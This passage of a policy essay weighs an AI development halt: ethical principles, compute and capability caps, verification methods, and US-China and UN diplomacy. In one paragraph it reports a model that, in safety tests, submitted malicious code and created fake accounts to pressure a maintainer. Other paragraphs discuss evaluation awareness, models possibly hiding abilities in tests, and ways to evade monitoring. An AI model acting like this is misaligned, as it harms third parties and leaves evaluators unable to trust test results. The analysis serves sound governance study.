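The weak version of the precautionary principle says that uncertainty does not justify inaction, which is close to what governments adopted in the Rio Declaration. It supports testing, monitoring and preparing for a halt, but not necessarily a halt itself.

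Under the strong version, nobody may do anything that could cause a catastrophe until they have shown it is safe. This supports a halt even if the risk is low or unknown. Häggström comes close to this view when he says developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He also argues that current tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might hide its abilities. Together, the two claims amount to a ban until someone invents better methods.

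The usual objection to strong precaution is that a halt also has grave risks. Other opponents fear tyranny and secret development. Bostrom also worries that people might judge an early pause pointless and then refuse a later one they needed. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where fewer outsiders would see it. A temporary halt could become permanent if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Applied consistently, strong precaution would forbid the halt too until its advocates had proved it safe, and they can't do that either.

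The rule that people should avoid whichever option has the worst possible outcome doesn't settle whether to halt AI, because the worst outcomes of a halt include extinction in a pandemic that AI could have prevented. A defender of a halt could make a more promising argument from reversibility, since governments can lift a halt that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can undo extinction. This is a good reason to prefer a halt when the evidence is poor, provided that the halt can end.

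### What a 1% risk would justify

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, and a ten-year halt spent on safety research would halve that risk to 0.5%. The principles lead to different conclusions about whether this would justify a halt.

| Principle | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people now alive | No halt, if AI would prevent 30% of deaths | AI would prevent less than about 7% of deaths during the halt |
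| Expected deaths, including future people | Halt, even if later centuries each carry a 20% risk | The halt would probably become permanent, or would add as much extinction risk as it removed |
| Consent to imposed risk | Halt until people agree | An informed majority accepts the gamble, or the risk falls below about 0.1% |
| Weak precaution | Safety measures, but not necessarily a halt | Milder measures prove unable to contain the danger |
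| Strong precaution | Halt | Developers demonstrate safety, or the halt proves comparably dangerous |

Halving a 5% risk would cut it by 2.5 percentage points, and the calculation for people now alive would then also favour a halt. The result of that calculation therefore changes somewhere between 1% and 5%, within the range that surveys of experts can't narrow down. The results under the other principles depend less on the exact figure, so someone who accepts one of those principles can reasonably reach a view on a halt before forecasters agree.

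Researchers could learn more about several of the other facts. The value of waiting a year depends on how fast safety work reduces the danger, which they could estimate by checking whether each year's alignment methods prevent more of the known kinds of misbehaviour in the same models. Clinical trials of treatments designed with AI would show whether AI can soon prevent a large share of deaths or whether testing and manufacturing will hold it back for a decade. Pollsters could ask people in many countries, including China, whether they would accept a stated risk of extinction for a stated chance of a much longer life.

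## Can a halt be defined and checked?

Even a justified halt would fail if its rules covered the wrong systems or if nobody could detect violations. Lawmakers need a test to identify dangerous AI before it does damage, and inspectors need something they can measure to check compliance.

### Why intent is a poor test

The simplest rule, a ban on AI built to harm people, might work for some autonomous weapons, but frontier developers train one general model and leave customers to find uses for it. A model that helps a chemist design an antibiotic has learned much of the chemistry a poisoner needs. This dual-use problem is harder for AI than for nuclear power. An inspector can measure how highly a state has enriched its uranium, and a bomb normally needs far higher enrichment than a power station does. The chips and code behind a general-purpose model look much the same whether its owner is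 planning a medical service or a weapon, and the owner can change the plan after an inspection.

A rule about intent would also miss misaligned AI. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in some test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the most serious one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but attributed the incident partly to failures of alignment. A ban on AI designed to harm would not have applied to the model, because nobody had built it to attack strangers.

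Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, defines dangerous systems by what they can do. His definition includes any system that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop such a system, or be modified to do either. This describes the danger better, but it is broad. A model that could do no great harm itself would still count if it could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system can do that.

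### Three possible rules

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden uses | Acts people can name in advance, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Harm that nobody intended or foresaw | Use the system in secret, or call the use something else |
| Cap on training compute | Large training runs, whatever their purpose | Capable models that need little compute | Build on an existing model, or spend more compute on running it |
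| Cap on measured capability | Systems that show a dangerous ability in tests | Abilities that testers don't look for or can't bring out | Make the model do badly in tests, or add abilities afterwards |

Banning only listed uses would sacrifice the fewest benefits, since hospitals and factories could keep using the same models. But it isn't really a halt, because developers could keep building more capable systems. It is also hard to police. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that checks on public AI products would not reveal private uses such as cyberattacks, and that a dishonest operator might recognise an inspector's questions and fake the answers. Narrow military applications may need only small models, which are easier to hide.

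A cap on training compute applies before the dangerous model exists. This matters because a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting the model afterwards would not reassure a rival, because nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive.

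A cap on measured capability comes closest to limiting what people fear. It would allow a large but harmless model and stop a small but dangerous one. But developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it after training, when the problem of deleting it has already arisen. Testing at regular intervals during training would help if the tests work.

### How quickly a compute cap weakens

Recent evidence counts against compute caps. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. Anthropic had earlier called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation when it supported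 SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish now says that this threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation.

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates its growth by comparing the capabilities of successive models with the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations could, after two years, reach a capability that would have taken 36 times as many operations (6 × 6) at the start.

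Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The range makes an enormous difference to an inspector. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁶ in just under four months. Two years later, far fewer could produce an equally capable model in the same time:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the fixed cap buys after two years | Chips that can do the work of today's 10,000 |
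|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 times as much | About 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 36 times as much | About 280 |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times as much | About 3 |

These figures assume that progress continues during the halt. A treaty that restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would slow that progress, and so would having fewer chips, because researchers could run fewer experiments. But Finke points out that a limit on compute alone would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than the compute developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms would still improve the models.

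Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. But if methods become six times more efficient each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. After five years, a training run could match today's 10²⁶ operations with about 1.3 × 10²², close to the level below which the draft treaty would not monitor training.

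The disclosure may be less damaging than it first appears. In a discussion started by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one forum user worried that small, unmonitored clusters might already be enough for dangerous work. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models could exclude the strongest ones. He guessed that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 might still need about 10²⁶ operations, even with this year's better methods. If so, a cap somewhat below 10²⁶ could still hold back the most capable systems, at least for a while.

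Developers can also gain capability outside the training run. Two 2026 surveys, *Beyond Training* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describe the main methods. A developer can adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, or train a new model on a stronger one's output. A developer can also use more compute for inference (running the finished model) by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference, yet none of the legal thresholds it examines counts inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

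A cap could close some of these gaps if it counted all the compute that went into a model, including any inherited from earlier models. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters, inspectors will already be watching those clusters. A compute cap is still the easiest of the three rules to check, but it works best as a temporary limit that governments lower often.

### Can anyone measure capability directly?

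In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. Each company would commit not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is useful because it is available early and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

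But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. Conversely, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but that measured capability has not accelerated as much. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could make their models less safe.

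Tests of finished models avoid this problem, and a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have held back. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes it harder to rule out that the model held back. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

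The 96% figure comes from tests of alignment, not of dangerous abilities, and it doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour 96% of the time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers looked inside the released model for signs that it thought it was being tested and that this affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's choices.

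All this makes a high score much better evidence than a low one, though it doesn't show that models are hiding dangerous abilities. A capability cap relies on low scores to clear systems as safe, so it would be more reliable for a cooperative developer that wanted to know the truth than for a state that had trained its model to fail.

Anthropic proposes combining measurements of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to examine and these measurements to decide which to stop. This is probably better than any single rule, but it gives a reluctant government more to dispute.

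A limit on research effort would shift the difficulty to defining which research counts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every task their chips perform and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply, since an experiment meant to improve safety may also improve performance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and its embedded evaluators are meant to monitor that division.

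### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that:

- a developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims
- those models have the properties the rules require
- the developer has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of scattered chips working together

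A state that wants to cheat will exploit whatever inspectors do worst, so even excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if the state can hide a large one.

| Method | How it would work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Officials follow chips from the factory to declared sites | Practical for new chips, much harder for those already sold |
| Inspections and intelligence | Inspectors visit sites, while agencies use satellites, informants and intercepted messages | Available now, if states allow the visits |
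| Whistle-blowing and interviews | Staff report violations or answer inspectors' questions | Almost ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Power monitoring | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did | Needs further research and secure equipment |
| Network monitoring | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs further research and new devices |
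| Checks built into chips | Each chip keeps a secure record of what it ran | Basic security features exist, but states could probably defeat them |

Chip tracking is promising because a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because hidden data centres would be hard to detect. Barnett proposes that new chips should work only if they report their location. But smugglers have already hidden some chips, and governments may refuse to declare those at military sites. Satellites could supplement the records by spotting construction, since even the fastest-built frontier data centres have taken about four months to build.

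Power and network monitoring would show what known chips are doing. For example, an operator might declare that a cluster spent the week answering customers' questions. Sensors would estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results matched and the declared tasks accounted for all the computing, the cluster could have done little secret training. Some monitoring devices could be added to existing chips, but checks built into the hardware might require replacing chips, which would take years.

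The methods that depend on people are closest to ready. A large training project has many staff, any of whom might reveal a violation, but a loyal or frightened team might keep quiet. Barnett warns that interviews would reveal much less if AI systems did the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises the danger that very capable AI could help violators defeat the checks.

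*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research is much further along. They also want safeguards against the monitors, who could steal secrets or gain too much power.

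Governments could check a cruder halt today. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that an immediate pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector can confirm that a machine has no power without understanding what it was running. But a shutdown would also cut off hospitals, businesses and everyone else who depends on existing AI, which is much more disruption than most advocates of a halt have in mind. Better verification would let the data centres switch back on. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think it could also widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

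### When training runs get smaller

The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe cover work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁶ operations falls within that range today, but if efficiency improved sixfold each year, an equivalent run would need only about 280 chips in two years. Inspectors would then have to check many more buildings, including those of universities and ordinary companies, and a small violation could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

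An auditing error that would be tolerable in a slowdown can be too large for a halt meant to prevent every large training run. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could limit the error in their scheme to about 6%, even when a company is trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three weeks.

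A developer might also spread one run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that recent methods have made this more feasible. He recommends that owners register any cluster above a certain speed or amount of memory, with chip tracking, whistle-blowers and forensic accounting to support the register. The memory threshold is useful because training large models takes a lot of memory. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for the unusual traffic between sites, though a skilled cheat might disguise it. Each of these measures would put more people under surveillance.

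### What a demonstration would have to show

Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects in which experts try to defeat the checks. The most convincing trial would use a working data centre with thousands of chips. A team with a state's resources would hide forbidden training among ordinary customer requests, and inspectors from rival countries would try to find it without seeing the operator's secrets. In some rounds the team would obey the rules, so the organisers could count false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 sites a month and wrongly accused 1% of them, they would cause ten international disputes a month.

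Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation immediately. If they had an independent 50% chance of detecting a run each month, they would catch a four-month run 94% of the time, but a one-month run only half the time. The organisers should therefore repeat the trial with shorter and more scattered runs until the inspectors fail. A halt is checkable if the smallest run inspectors reliably catch is much smaller than the smallest run that could produce a dangerous system. If it were 100 times smaller, the margin would last about two and a half years with efficiency improving sixfold a year, and longer if limits on research slowed that improvement.

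The trial would also have to cover hidden chips. The United States and China could compare factory and sales records with the chips inspectors had located, and the number missing would have to be too small for a dangerous run. A capability cap would need its own trial, in which developers secretly trained some models to conceal a dangerous skill and evaluators tried to tell them from harmless ones. If the evaluators couldn't do that reliably, a low test score would not be enough to clear a rival's model.

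## Can rival states and different cultures agree?

Inspectors can check a halt only if governments have agreed to one. Governments may fail to agree because their peoples hold different values, for instance about privacy or state surveillance. They may also fail because each would gain from having the strongest AI, even if their values are identical. The remedy depends on the cause. Diplomats can often find wording that several moral traditions accept, but wording alone won't reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat.

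### How far values differ

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena made the best-known comparison of AI ethics codes in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They examined 84 documents from governments, companies, professional bodies and other organisations. Five principles appeared in more than half of them:

| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
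| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and the documents often used the same word for different demands. "Transparency" might mean publishing a system's code or explaining a decision to the person it affects. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. The review is therefore better evidence of agreement among rich countries than of agreement worldwide.

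In the Moral Machine, an online game that reached far more people, players decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories. Players nearly everywhere preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied, and countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for the young was weaker in an Eastern group, which included Japan, China and several Muslim countries, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in a Southern group, mostly Latin American. The players were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so they did not represent their countries.

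Neither study shows whether cultures could agree about extinction. In the Moral Machine, someone always dies and players differ over who it should be, a choice that doesn't arise if everyone would die. The widespread preference for saving more lives is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how much risk people would accept for a cure, or whether they would trust a foreign government to stop when theirs did. Most of the documents in the 2019 review concerned ordinary products and services.

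Newer surveys find that countries differ widely in how hopeful they are about AI. In an Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents answered online and were probably more urban and educated than the population as a whole. The Pew Research Center, in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The two countries are allies, so attitudes to AI don't follow alliances. A hopeful public might resent a halt more, because it expects to lose more. But people who disagree about what AI will do can still agree that extinction would be terrible.

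Scientists from rival countries have agreed on specific AI policies as well as general principles. The first International Dialogue on AI Safety met near Oxford in October 2023, and its participants included Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their joint statement, printed in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models. They also wanted red lines that would require every copy of an AI system to be shut down at once if the system crossed them.

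Later meetings made the proposals more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, participants suggested red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceives its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, participants called for international work on verification and emergency preparedness.

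These scientists spoke only for themselves, and people who attend a conference on AI safety are likely to be worried about AI already. But they show that people working in either country's institutions can reach nearly the same conclusions about loss of control. That makes it hard to argue that Chinese and Western moral traditions are too different for a treaty on the subject.

Differences in values become a bigger obstacle as a treaty covers more subjects. China's rules for generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a binding principle that AI must respect political speech would conflict with Chinese law. Negotiators could leave such matters out of an agreement about AI systems copying themselves or escaping human control.

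### What China has proposed

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It supports human control of AI and risk-based testing, and claims an equal right for every country to develop the technology. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, a fairly clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. A year later, China published a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai.

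Beijing therefore favours rules made through the UN and open to every country. This gives China a larger coalition and more influence than an agreement among democracies would. As with Anthropic's proposals, self-interest is not a reason to dismiss China's. But they leave open the hardest question, which is what development must stop when the right to develop AI conflicts with the promise to keep it under control.

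China reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, in which he asked Washington to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the state-run *Global Times*, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

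Xiang's complaint suggests that chip controls may already be making China less willing to cooperate. Amodei could reply that China would race harder with more chips. Both arguments are about who would be stronger if talks failed, and neither depends on a disagreement about ethics.

The Chinese government sounded more receptive on December 8, two days after Amodei said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. It called for global regulation to ensure that people use AI safely, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026). Supporting a global framework does not commit China to a pause, so the statement is at most an opening for talks.

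### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could be valuable if an AI system in one country attacked something in the other, because leaders could quickly find out that nobody had ordered the attack.

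Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. It also reports that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

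A television interview is weaker evidence of an agreement than a joint text would be. The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance, a broader and vaguer phrase than Bessent's. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the military arrangement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone turned the system on earlier that day.

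The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was firmer, because both governments recorded it in their published accounts of the meeting. Even so, supporters of the idea had trouble turning it into a common rule. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The UN summary, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although in 2022 they had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have had several reasons, since the text also called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. But their votes show that governments can share a principle and still reject a common rule drafted by others.

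### The rest of the world

Many leaders asked for stronger AI controls at the UN in September 2026. According to Aguirre's statement, on September 21 a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected global regulation the same day.

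Twenty-two countries are a small part of the UN's membership, and none of them has as much frontier AI as the United States or China. They can still matter, because European governments can keep unsafe products out of a large market, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

Countries without frontier AI want protection from it and a share of it. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, told a forum in New York on September 23 that the effects of autonomous weapons would extend beyond a few technologically advanced states. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) also quotes him as saying that rules must assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests". A country that gives up a cheap weapon while its neighbour keeps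 one faces, on a smaller scale, the same problem as a great power whose rival does not match its restraint.

Many of these countries have had little say so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. A halt negotiated by Washington and Beijing could add to the grievance, since both would keep their present models and data centres while other countries agreed not to catch up. Poorer countries would probably want something in return, such as access to medical AI or a vote in the organisation that enforced the halt. These demands also reflect interests, but they are easier to address than the fear of losing a war because money and council seats can satisfy them.

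### The test case of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons should be an easier subject for negotiators than superintelligence, because they already exist, they already have victims, and negotiators can describe them without predicting the future. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

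The General Assembly votes by majority, and its results look very different. Its First Committee, where every member state has a vote, handles disarmament before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
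| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and the 2024 totals from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). China abstained in 2023 and again in 2025. It has said it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 definition covers only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would restrict China very little.

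The opponents have hardly any culture or religion in common, but Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States each face armed enemies and expect new weapons to help. The American position also changed much faster than American values could have. The United States was not among the opponents or abstainers in 2023, but it voted no in 2025, under a different president. India moved the other way and was no longer among the opponents in 2025.

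However, the 164 governments that voted in favor may not all want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticizes the 2025 text for asking only for further work "with a view to future negotiations". A country gives up nothing by voting for that, especially if it couldn't build such weapons anyway. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft, and a year later more than 70 were.

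The experts did make progress. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in early September on a text defining the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 21, begin negotiating a binding protocol. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

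JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties told their expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 instead of starting treaty negotiations, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. It also reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. In Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the word "negotiate" was dropped and that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. Russia had also blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the week in informal meetings.

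Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said governments had decided it was enough to talk for a fourteenth year. The Swiss view is defensible because the group now has a deadline and a draft, but any party can still block a binding result in 2028.

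Bessent announced on November 20 that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in every military decision that used AI. The conference ended the next day without the binding rules that the United States had opposed, so disagreement about whether human control is good can't explain the result. The American position is not strictly inconsistent, since a government can want human control and believe that its own officers should decide what that means without being bound by a treaty.

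Supporters could try to get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a state can propose a protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and that if 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. The campaign counts 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as the states that banned cluster munitions did through the "Oslo Process" of 2007 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the resulting treaty, so either route might produce a treaty without the countries whose weapons matter most.

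Superintelligence differs from these weapons in ways that could make agreement easier or harder. An autonomous drone gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence nobody could control would threaten its owner too, so the great powers have a better reason to hold back. The leading developers are also in very few countries, and a deal between the United States and China would not need 128 signatures. But general AI is worth far more money than a drone, and its danger is harder to demonstrate to sceptical military leaders.

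### Accidents as warnings

Many people expect governments to agree only after something goes badly wrong. An accident could make agreement easier by lowering the value leaders place on racing. Suppose a state scores the outcome as 10 if both it and its rival hold back, 8 if it alone races, 4 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than two-thirds. If an accident lowers the state's score for racing alone to 4 and for both racing to 2, the chance only has to be more than a quarter. The two governments could then choose to hold back without trusting each other much more than before.

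History offers some evidence that a serious incident can push states to agree. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have had a similar but milder effect, since the UN panel's warning and the US–China safety channel both followed within about two months.

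But the Chernobyl conventions dealt with information and assistance, and countries went on building reactors. A larger disaster may not produce faster agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States did not join them. Governments may also draw the wrong lesson from an AI accident, either fixing the particular fault and continuing or deciding that they want such a destructive technology as a weapon. If rival states suspected each other of causing the accident, that suspicion could lead to the war that a treaty was meant to prevent.

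There is also a moral objection to planning on a disaster, which is that it counts the deaths of strangers as a step towards a goal they never agreed to die for. Advocates of a halt make the same complaint about AI companies, that they put people at risk without their consent. Such a plan also gives campaigners a reason to keep quiet about cheap safeguards and fanatics a reason to cause a disaster.

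Preparing for an accident is much easier to defend than waiting for one. Diplomats could draft a text now and keep it ready, while engineers do everything they can to make sure nobody needs it. They would be acting wrongly only if they did less to prevent the accident because they hoped to use it.

### Unrest over lost jobs

Job losses might persuade governments that the risk of extinction does not move. People find it hard to imagine a superintelligence, but they know when an employer has replaced them. If AI put tens of millions out of work in a few years, workers in both the United States and China might demand limits, and the Communist Party fears unrest at least as much as an American president fears losing an election. Amodei's suggestion that Beijing might slow AI to protect the Party's rule rests on similar reasoning.

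This has not happened on any large scale, since AI has had little effect on total employment so far. Even if it did, workers might not ask for the kind of halt that would reduce the risk of extinction. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts, but they did not try to stop anyone from training a more capable model. A dangerous AI could remain inside a laboratory without putting anyone out of work, and one that could replace every call-centre worker might be otherwise harmless. A government could also calm the unrest with unemployment pay and let the research continue.

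Repression is another possibility. When English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of troops, and the factories kept their machines. Competition between countries would make concessions even harder, because a country that protected its workers from automation could lose exports to one that didn't.

Relying on unemployment raises the same moral problem as relying on accidents, though the harm is slower. Campaigners who needed people to be poor and angry would have a reason to oppose retraining or income support. They might also recruit workers for a cause the workers don't share, since a person who wants her job back may be happy for AI research to continue if she gets a decent pension. That objection weakens if the campaigners are open about their aims. Workers have their own claim to a say in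 how AI changes their lives, and two groups can honestly support the same law for different reasons.

### Acts that would show agreement

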